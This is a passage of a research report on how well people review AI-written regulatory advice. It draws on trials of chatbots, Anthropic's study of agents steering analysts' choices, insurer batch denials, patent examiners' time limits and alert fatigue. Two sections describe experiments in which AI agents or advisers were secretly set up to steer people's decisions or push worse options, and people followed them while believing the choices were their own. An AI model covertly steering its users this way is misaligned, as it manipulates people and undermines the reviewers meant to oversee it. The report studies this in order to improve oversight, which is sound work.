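| Optional chatbot | 1,285 | 1,072 | 17% |
| Required chatbot, gives advice | 1,301 | 908 | 30% |
| Required chatbot, prompts reflection | 1,221 | 791 | 35% |

Most of the increase in dropout came from having to use a chatbot and wait for its replies, since the group that received advice lost nearly as many people as the reflective group. Their median completion times were almost identical. The people who stayed may have been more patient or more interested in AI than those who left, so comparisons between groups are less reliable than in an ordinary randomised trial.

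Compliance staff cannot leave a review as easily as an online survey, but they can type anything into a box to get past the questions. BIT also gave participants two later problems without AI and found no significant difference between the groups, so neither approach taught people to avoid the biases on their own. The reflective chatbot's questioning differs from having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's, because the chatbot was told never to give an answer.

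### What OpenAI and Anthropic want from their models

Firms do not fully control the wording of AI advice, because developers train general behaviours into their models. OpenAI describes the behaviour it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version had a rule titled "Provide information without giving regulated advice". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* notes that OpenAI's usage policy also contains a line about advice that "requires a license".

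OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganises the Model Spec around five values, three of which bear on regulatory advice. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes the model being truthful about its uncertainty, human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves, and care includes following professional norms. A model that met these aims would identify the doubtful part of its advice and give the user enough information to judge it.

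The new Model Spec text comes close to combining BIT's two chatbots. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model may raise overlooked consequences and help users reflect, but should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as their decision. The model could answer the question from the owner who wants to sell next week and also mention that a product recall would cost more than a delay.

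Another change could make the advice harder to review. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can follow users' preferences more closely. An owner who finds caveats annoying may ask for short, confident answers, but under user sign-off she also has to review them. The honesty requirement should stop a model from hiding real doubt, but it may not preserve the detail that would help her check the advice. OpenAI also says that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

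Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude to express neither more nor less confidence than it has, and counts unnecessary warnings and disclaimers as a fault. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. The two companies' aims for legal advice seem similar, since both favour specific statements of doubt. Neither document is evidence that such statements help reviewers catch more errors.

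### One question, two answers

The case that Perplexity got wrong shows how much wording can change a reviewer's task. A seller in India breaks a contract, and the buyer asks what it must do before it hires someone else and charges the seller for the cost. Under section 20(2) of the amended Specific Relief Act, the buyer must first give the seller at least 30 days' written notice. Here are two invented answers with the same mistake:

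> You can hire a replacement and recover the cost once you have given the seller seven days to put things right. Confidence: 9 out of 10.

> You can hire a replacement and recover the cost if you first give the seller written notice under section 20(2) of the Specific Relief Act. I think the notice period is seven days, but I have not checked the text as amended in 2018. Have you sent a written notice, and on what date?

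A reviewer who sees the first answer can judge whether seven days sounds reasonable, and it does. To check that it is correct, she must work out which law applies and find the right section. The confidence score gives her little reason to do so, and nothing in the answer suggests that phoning the seller would not be enough.

The second answer directs her to one subsection and one number. If she opens the current text, she will see "thirty days" and correct the mistake without researching contract law. The closing question also lets her check the facts against the buyer's correspondence. If no written notice exists, the buyer is not ready to hire anyone, whatever the notice period.

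If she doesn't open the statute, the second answer is as wrong as the first, and its careful wording may even reassure her. It also focuses her attention on the notice period, so she might correct seven days to thirty, sign the advice, and never ask whether the contract contains a clause that rules out this remedy.

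## Missing requirements, judgement calls and the knowledge a reviewer needs

Most sign-off procedures require little more than comparing the advice with its source, as a reviewer does when she opens the statute and corrects seven days to thirty. Some faults go undetected however carefully she compares the two. The AI may have left out a requirement, chosen one answer to an open question without mentioning the other, or made a mistake that she does not know enough to recognise.

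### Requirements the AI leaves out

Suppose the payroll manager from the earlier example asks an AI system what federal wage law requires her firm to record about each hourly employee. The AI lists ten items and correctly cites 29 CFR 516.2 for each. She looks up all ten, finds them in the regulation and signs. The section contains twelve items, so she has approved an accurate but incomplete list.

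Her method would not reliably find the other two duties, because she starts each check from a sentence in the answer and looks up the matching passage in the regulation, so nothing directs her to the passages the AI skipped. Checking the ten items again, or having a colleague check them, would only confirm the same ten. She might happen to notice a missing duty on a page she has open, but not if it were in another section.

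To find the gap, she has to start from the regulation. She numbers every duty in the section and then looks for each one in the AI's list.

| Items in section 516.2(a) | In the AI's answer? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 4: name, home address, sex and occupation | Yes | No change |
| 3: date of birth, if the employee is under 19 | No | She adds it, because the firm hires teenagers every summer |
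| 5: the time and day on which the workweek begins | No | She adds it for everyone |
| 6 to 12: pay rate, hours, ordinary earnings, overtime pay, additions and deductions, total wages, date and period of payment | Yes | No change |

The fifth item matters because overtime depends on the hours worked in each workweek, and nobody can check it without knowing when the week starts.

A reviewer who lists the duties in one section of a regulation can use that list to catch only omissions from that section. Even if the manager had corrected the AI's earlier answer on keeping payroll records from two years to three, she could still have shredded some too early, because federal tax rules require employers to keep employment tax records for at least four years. State law may add other duties. She therefore needs a regulator's checklist or someone who knows the field to find out which laws apply before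 she lists the duties. The list also has to draw on official guidance, since a regulation may not state a duty explicitly, as with process validation in the Purolea case.

An AI system can help write the list, but if it isn't given the rule's text, it may omit the same duty from both the advice and the list. It is safer to give the system the full text and have it number every duty in order, so that the manager can compare the list with the text paragraph by paragraph. The firm can then use the list for every later answer on the subject until the rule changes.

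Researchers who use AI to survey scientific literature have a similar problem. *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a report by the American research institute Ai2 on its interviews with 17 scientists, notes that they need to check whether the system overlooked conflicting evidence as well as whether the cited papers support its claims. Nobody has a complete list of the evidence on a scientific question. Regulated firms are better off because most of their obligations are written down.

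### When both readings are defensible

Advice can be complete and accurate and still make a choice that the reviewer should have made. Suppose an American delivery company asks whether its drivers are employees or independent contractors. Under federal wage law, the answer depends on several factors, including how much control the company has over the work and whether the drivers can make their own profit or loss. An honest adviser could often argue for either answer. If the AI argues only for "contractor", a reviewer can confirm every fact and citation without learning how strong the case for "employee" was.

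Anthropic ran a randomised trial of judgement calls in data analysis. *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (Anthropic, 27 October 2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter. To test it, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*) had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse a data set with an AI agent. Causal inference is the work of judging from data whether one thing causes another.

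The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative with a voluntary advisory service, which about 40 per cent of its members had joined. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the board wanted to extend the service if it raised productivity by about 3 to 4 per cent and end it otherwise. The board had not defined productivity. The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options, before they could answer.

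| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per hectare | Yield for each dollar of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Changes before and after joining | Direct comparison, adjusted for other differences |
| Which farms to cover | Those that joined | All members |
| How to weight farms | Equally | By how much they produce |

A coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour for each of the four decisions, and a fifth flip did the same for the final recommendation. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts worked for about an hour and did not know the agent had an assigned preference.

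On the four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. They would have chosen it about 50 per cent of the time if the agent had had no influence. Reversing the agent's preference changed the share of analysts who chose a given option by 72 percentage points.

On 77 per cent of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no view yet. On 39 per cent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also changed the minds of people who had already chosen. When it disagreed with them, 60 per cent changed their choice, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

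The direct effect on the final recommendation is uncertain. The agent's preference raised the share of analysts recommending its side by 17 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). It also appeared to make analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but the evidence for this was weaker (p = 0.11).

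Even so, the agent may have had a large indirect effect. Excluding analysts who recommended a one-year trial of the service, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of recommendations to extend or end it, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but the mechanism is simple. Each decision could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points, and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 per cent. Similarly, a reviewer could decide for herself whether the drivers are contractors, but the AI may already have influenced her answer by deciding which facts count as control.

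### Reasons that came from the agent

When the analysts had to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. The analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52 per cent considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The analysts may have known that the AI agent influenced them, even though they didn't mention it. They had to explain why a choice was sound, which doesn't depend on who first thought of the argument for it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. In either case, most of them would have given sensible reasons on a sign-off form that asked for them, and an inspector could not have told which reasons came from the agent.

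People gave similarly unhelpful accounts of their own judgements long before AI agents. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price influenced the estate agents' valuations as much as the students', but the students admitted this, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own professional judgement. The experiment also suggests that a human colleague who argued for one side first might have influenced the analysts in Anthropic's trial. The trial had no group with a human adviser, so it cannot show how much of the effect was due to AI.

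The trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues has other limits. They registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. There was one task, with invented data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. A trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference between such groups, but it would probably have detected immunity among experienced analysts.

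### The analysts who worked without the agent

The trial also gives a reason to use the agent. Another 11 analysts did the task without it, and 55 per cent of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with the agent. The analysts without the agent took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for those who used it.

The 11 analysts who worked without AI chose to do so, so this comparison is not randomised. They may have been less familiar with current tools, more pressed for time or less skilled at this kind of analysis, and any of these could have led to more flaws even if the agent made no difference. The percentages correspond to six of 11 analyses without the agent and three of 50 with it. With only 11 people, the true rate of flaws without the agent could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 83 per cent. Chance alone is unlikely to explain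 such a large gap, but differences between the people in the two groups might explain much of it.

If the benefit is real, an ordinary quality check would show the firm only that benefit, as fewer coding errors and faster reports. The check would not reveal the choices the agent had steered, since, as Cornelißen observes, reviewers looking for errors find nothing wrong with them.

### From farm data to ambiguous rules

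The trial resembles user sign-off more than professional sign-off, because the analysts worked with the agent and then submitted the result as their own. A business owner might similarly work out her duties with a chatbot and then confirm the conclusion. A lawyer who receives the finished advice is less invested in it, but may not see the interpretations that were dropped during the conversation. Lawyers also learn to argue both sides of a case, so they might ask for the opposing argument more often than the analysts did, though no experiment on ambiguous rules has tested this.

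A model has preferences even when it is not told to favour one side, so the agent's instruction to do so makes the trial less artificial than it may seem. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. People have preferences too. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis in which researchers' beliefs about immigration influenced choices such as which countries and survey years to include when they analysed a shared data set on support for social policy. In the paper's own tests, prompting two AI coding agents with an anti-immigration belief did not detectably change their average results.

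Different people therefore tend to favour different readings of a rule, while copies of one model may all favour the same one. Ten delivery companies with ten lawyers might adopt several readings of the rule on contractors. If all ten rely on the same model, they may all adopt the same reading, and each could take the others' agreement as a sign that it is safe. If a court then rejects that reading, all ten companies will be in trouble.

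A model's advice could also be biased towards someone's interests. In an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers were secretly set up to promote a worse option, which raised the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 79 to 87 per cent of participants still called these advisers helpful. A company that sells both compliance advice and filing services has a reason to favour readings that require more filings, and customer satisfaction would not be good evidence that it hadn't done so.

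Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the strongest argument for each option or ask for the user's view first, but the trial tested neither change. In *AI advice and expert judgment*, Turner (2026) says that before putting his name to an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why its choices fit the question and how the conclusions might change under the alternatives. The same standard would suit a reviewer of legal advice. For the delivery company, that means working out how much overtime it would owe if the drivers turned out to be employees.

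### What the reviewer needs to know

Users who sign off on an answer judge it with the same gaps in knowledge that made them ask. A professional is more likely to notice that a requirement is missing or that a familiar term has a special legal meaning, but may not know the facts. The payroll manager knows that the firm hires seventeen-year-olds every summer. An outside lawyer who reviews the AI's list of records may not know this, and so might see no reason to add dates of birth. Spotting some mistakes takes both kinds of knowledge, so a professional's sign-off works best if the user also confirms the facts.

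In a small study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying data science skills took the same hiring test with the same AI agent, thinking aloud as they worked. Those who delegated more to the agent finished more of the test but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions, so an employer who judged candidates by completed work would have favoured the wrong people. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, but they finished less.

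A much larger data set suggests that a reviewer needs a working knowledge of the field more than mastery of it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent. A model read each transcript, rated the user's expertise in the task and judged whether the session had succeeded. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 per cent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for users at intermediate level or above. Expertise meant knowledge of the problem, not of programming, so an accountant who had never programmed in Python would count as an expert if she specified the right reconciliation rules and noticed where the program broke them.

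These figures apply only roughly to reviewers. The model rated users who corrected the agent as more expert, so the ratings partly measure the skill they are supposed to explain. Success was also defined by whether users achieved what they set out to do. If a novice asked for a batch record, got one and was pleased with it, the session could count as a success even if the record left out a legal requirement. Expertise could therefore help more in finding omissions than the figures suggest.

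Knowledge does not protect a reviewer from every influence. The Transmitter also describes a study in which 50 professional mammogram readers worked with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled became significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used the tool. Six people are too few to support a general rule, but experience did not reliably help in Anthropic's trial either. Experts may be good at spotting a wrong answer but no better than anyone else at noticing that another answer would have been just as good.

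Experts can also give AI too little weight. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment in which 372 Danish general practitioners estimated the risk of a urinary tract infection. They gave an AI diagnosis less weight than a rapid test of equal value. A firm that replaces user sign-off with professional sign-off may therefore catch more of the AI's errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

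### Losing the skill to review

A competent reviewer may lose skill over time. Bainbridge warned in 1983 that operators who no longer run a plant by hand lose the skills they need when the automation fails. The best-known evidence of this effect with AI comes from colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

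All the doctors were experienced, and their detection rate fell by a fifth in only three months. But the study was observational, so the patients may have differed between the two periods. The clinics were also doing more colonoscopies in total, so tired or hurried doctors could explain part of the fall. Spotting a polyp on a moving image is a different skill from remembering that a regulatory duty exists. If regulatory knowledge fades more slowly, a compliance department might not notice a decline for years. On the other hand, these doctors still did many examinations without AI, while a compliance officer whose firm sends every question to an AI system first might get no unaided practice.

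People who learn their work with AI may never acquire the skills a reviewer needs. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the part of the quiz most like a reviewer's work. Unlike the colonoscopy study, this experiment was randomised, but it measured only what people learned in a single session.

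Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*, which summarises the results, says that supervising the company's AI takes technical skills that may erode when people rely on it too much. One engineer said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". These are workers' impressions, and the survey did not test anyone's skill.

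No published study appears to have measured such a loss of skill among lawyers or compliance staff. If it occurs, listing the duties a regulation imposes may be among the first skills to weaken, because reading and approving AI-written advice gives no practice in it. Reviewers could answer some questions without AI to keep in practice, but the firm would then lose some of the time it adopted AI to save.

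## Time, volume and the cost of saying no

A reviewer who knows the rules also needs enough time to apply them and an employer that makes it reasonably easy to refuse sign-off. Laboratory trials with planted errors last an hour or two, so they can't show what happens after someone has confirmed similar output every working day for years. Records from insurers, patent offices, hospitals and job centres give a better idea, though hardly any concern regulatory advice.

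### Denials by the batch

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A computer had picked out claims that did not match PXDX, Cigna's list of the tests and procedures it accepted for particular diagnoses. One former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took about ten seconds.

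According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in two months. At five minutes each, reviewing those claims would have taken one doctor about five years of full-time work.

Cigna designed the process to be fast. Denying a claim used to cost it up to a few hundred dollars, because a nurse and then a doctor had to review the claim, so paying was often cheaper. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, it expected to deny 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save $2.4 million. That is about $135 a claim, so a proper review could easily have cost more than it saved. On this account, the procedure gave Cigna's doctors nothing to check, whereas the students in the flight simulator had gauges.

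Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few of the errors would have come back to the doctors who made them. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Nobody has published the share of the 300,000 denials that were wrong. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said that PXDX existed to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a later court filing, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX was an "algorithm".

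Patients sued, and Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California considered the doctors' role in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The health plan promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button", because it conflicts with the plan's plain words. He had to assume at this stage that the patients' allegations were true, and he dismissed parts of the case. Three of the six patients could not pursue their complaints about PXDX because Cigna produced evidence that it had not used the system on their claims. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation* (2026), which schedules the patients' request to sue as a class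 for 29 October.

### Half the time for each patent

Smaller cuts in time can also change what reviewers decide. American patent examiners have a set number of hours for each application, and the allowance shrinks by 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion. For inventions in artificial intelligence, it fell from 45.1 hours at a junior grade to 23.4 at a senior one. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through their promotions.

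As a patent examiner's time fell by half, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, after allowing for years of experience. The paper's relative figures imply a rise from about 68% to between 77% and 87%. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and raised fewer objections that an invention was obvious. Those objections take the longest to make because the examiner has to piece them together from several older documents.

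This is better evidence than most studies of review provide, because it compares the same people before and after their review time fell, and supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field. The most senior promotions also free examiners from having a colleague check their work, which might explain part of the rise, but junior promotions don't remove that check.

A higher grant rate doesn't necessarily mean a higher error rate, but owners renewed the extra patents less often and other inventors cited them less. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new scholarship, covers the two researchers' later work. It says that the extra patents also seem to include more mistakes, judging by later challenges and by what foreign patent offices did with the same inventions. Rejections by hurried examiners did not lead to more appeals, so the mistakes were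 mainly in granting patents. The review also says that more thorough examination would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation.

Time pressure pushes examiners towards granting patents because the Patent Office must presume that an application is valid, so an examiner who does not set out a reason for rejecting it has to grant it. Sign-off usually works the same way, because a reviewer who runs out of time before finding a fault can record only her approval.

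Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the limit on reviewers' time as

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review in a period, L is the time that one proper review takes, and C is the reviewers' total time. Suppose a firm gets 1,000 AI answers a month and each needs ten minutes. That comes to 167 hours. If its reviewers have only 120, they can check 720 answers properly and sign the rest unread, or give each answer about seven minutes. If the volume doubles, each answer gets less than four.

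Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. In Naito's model, doubling their number delays overload by only 2.6 years if the work grows by 30 per cent a year. The model is for fields such as patent examination, where anyone may submit, and Naito calls the formula an uncalibrated hypothesis. A firm, by contrast, can limit how many questions its staff ask an AI system. But it probably adopted the system to ask more, and the employee who generates the advice may not be the one who has to check it.

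### Why routine dulls attention

Even with enough time, people respond less to something they have seen many times, an effect psychologists call habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015) scanned people's brains while showing them computer security warnings. Activity in the visual areas dropped sharply the second time someone saw a warning and kept falling with repetition. Warnings that changed their appearance held attention better. Someone who signs the same form under every piece of advice may soon stop taking in its wording, whatever it asks them to confirm.

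Hospitals have the longest experience of this problem. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006) found studies in which doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. In *Overrides of Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support Alerts in Outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors in outpatient clinics overrode about 53 per cent of alerts. The researchers judged about 53 per cent of those overrides appropriate. By that judgement, doctors wrongly overrode roughly 25 of every 100 alerts.

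Dismissing an alert lets a doctor get on with the prescription, just as signing a denial let a Cigna doctor get through a batch. Habituation makes people more likely to give whichever answer lets them continue. For the doctors who dismissed alerts, that meant rejecting what the computer told them, which looks like the opposite of automation bias, but with AI-generated regulatory advice the answer that lets users continue is normally yes.

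Repeated prompts may matter more than a heavy workload. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*, studied 112 primary care clinicians. Each additional reminder during a patient's visit made the clinician about 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder, and acceptance also fell as more of the reminders were repeats. Workload by itself had no detectable effect. This suggests that a firm that cannot hire more reviewers could still gain something by not asking them to confirm the same point twice.

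Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, normally asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of these requests. Anthropic gave fatigue as one reason for letting software decide some of them. The approval rate alone cannot show that users review badly, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

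Many users stop confirming each step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, so they had apparently moved from approving each action to watching for problems. This may suit software development, where a programmer can usually undo a bad change, but it is less suitable for a filing that has already gone to a regulator.

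### Rare errors

Habituation affects how people respond to the request for approval. Rarity separately affects the search for mistakes, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did.

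A searcher has to decide when to stop looking. If picture after picture contains no target, stopping a little earlier each time saves effort and is almost never wrong, so the searcher drifts towards a quick "no". The searcher also needs more evidence before treating an odd-looking shape as suspicious, because such a shape is more likely to be harmless when targets are rare. Both changes make sense for someone who only wants to be right most of the time, but not for a reviewer.

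Spotting a tool differs from spotting a wrong rule, so the size of the effect in compliance work is unknown. Users checking regulatory advice might reasonably be expected to have at least as much trouble, because the searchers knew what a tool looked like, whereas a misstated notice period looks just like a correct one.

### When refusing takes more work

The design of a form can also influence the decision. The UK Home Office's IPIC tool (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) recommends cases for immigration officials to act on. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, based on internal documents that the campaign group obtained after a year of requests, says that officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. They also have less time to change an acceptance than a rejection.

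Suppose an official gets 60 recommendations a day and has doubts about ten of them. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes five minutes of writing, rejecting all ten takes her 50 minutes. She might accept some of them just to save time, even if she doesn't trust the computer. She will set aside her mild doubts first, and these are the cases where a second look would have been most useful.

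The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information in the UK, sets out the Home Office's account in its *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024). The department said it has no targets for acceptances or rejections and encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations. It said an accepted recommendation takes effect only after an official also enters the action in another system. It also said that the tool only helps decide which case to deal with next, and that it checks a random sample of the data and rules every year. The ICO accepted this description, but it was ruling on whether the department could withhold parts of its documents and did not test how carefully officials review recommendations.

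Privacy International has since complained about IPIC and a second tool. Its 94-page submission accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" that encourage officials to accept recommendations, according to Computer Weekly. The public documents do not show how often officials reject recommendations, so there is no way to tell how much difference the form makes.

Asking officials to explain a rejection is reasonable, because the explanations show a tool's owners where it goes wrong and discourage officials from overriding it on a whim. A form could also ask for a reason when they accept, which would remove the imbalance but double the writing. Reviewers who accept may just copy the AI's own reasons, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's farm trial did.

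An override rate is available for Poland, though not for IPIC. From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a standard set of questions. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile got very little. Counsellors could change the profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reports that they did so in only 0.58 per cent of cases, or about one in 170. Explanations for the low figure include lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government later abolished it.

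Even this figure may not capture every disagreement. The counsellor interviewed the unemployed person and entered the answers, so a counsellor who disagreed with the likely result could have recorded an answer differently instead of overriding the result. A compliance officer can similarly reword a question until the AI gives the answer she expects, and the record will then show only agreement.

### Officials who disagree with the machine

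Other officials do not defer so readily. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 people, the last group all civil servants. Participants made a decision about teachers' contracts with the help of a prediction about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that the same prediction came from a human expert. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu found this comparison missing from the medical trial. There was no evidence of automation bias in any of the three experiments, as participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

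In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow a prediction, whatever its source, when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show it. They took part soon after a national scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If selective adherence extends beyond stereotypes, a business owner may be less likely to question an AI system's advice when it is what she hoped to hear.

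*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines real decisions by child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call screeners there use a computer score of a child's risk to help decide whether the county should investigate a report of possible abuse or neglect. For a time, a software fault miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw wrong scores. The researchers later worked out the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. This held even for the high scores that screeners could override only with a supervisor's approval, so extra work does not always stop people from rejecting a recommendation.

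The screeners did not need to discover the fault, because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. When the score did not fit this information, they seem to have given the information more weight. The study relied on an accident, not random assignment, and it does not give a detection rate that a firm could use. It does show that people can filter out some of a computer's errors in their ordinary work.

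*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with an AI system's recommendations. Those given a system that discriminated were as likely to follow it as those given one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not remove the discrimination. Their own preferences and what they believed to be their employer's interest also affected their choices.

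### What reviewers had besides the advice

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the reviewers had very different things to set against the computer's output.

| Reviewers | Other evidence available to them | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna's doctors | Patient files, which they did not open | They signed denials in batches |
| Polish counsellors | An interview with the unemployed person | They changed 0.58% of profiles |
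| Allegheny call screeners | The caller's account and county records | They followed wrong scores less than right ones |
| Professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment | Each applicant's details | They followed fair and unfair systems equally |

Evidence from another source seems to help reviewers if it bears on the particular error. An Allegheny screener could compare a high score with a trivial complaint. The professionals in the European experiment could read each application, but discrimination often appears only in the pattern across many decisions. A reviewer who checks AI-generated regulatory advice one answer at a time would have the same difficulty with a system that always reads ambiguous rules leniently, because each answer could look defensible.

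Prior knowledge gives people a reason to use the other evidence. Call screening predates the score, and the job taught screeners what a serious case sounds like. The payroll manager who asks how long to keep her records has no such expectation to compare with the answer. She would be better able to judge an answer about facts she deals with every week, such as which employees work overtime.

Reviewers also need time to use their knowledge and evidence. Patent examiners are experts who can search millions of documents, but they still granted more applications when they had fewer hours. The Polish counsellors overrode the computer in only one of every 170 cases. They had met the people they were profiling, so they should have had grounds to override it more often, unless it was remarkably good. Pressure from supervisors or a heavy caseload would explain the low rate. This explanation fits the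 results but isn't established, because nobody has run an experiment that varies knowledge, evidence and workload separately.

### What lay users say they check

People who use a chatbot for their own legal problems often have neither a professional's knowledge nor an employer's review procedure. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, searched six Reddit forums for posts from January 2023 to January 2026 and found 153 first-person accounts of using AI for a real legal problem. Most involved drafting a letter or document, and ChatGPT appeared in 90 per cent.

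Only 17.3 per cent of the accounts described an independent check, such as consulting a lawyer, an official source or another AI system. In 15 of these 153 accounts, the writer had compared several AI systems, which is a weak check if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. In 19.6 per cent of all the accounts, the writer asked the forum about the AI's advice while there was still time to change course. At least 63 per cent mentioned neither step.

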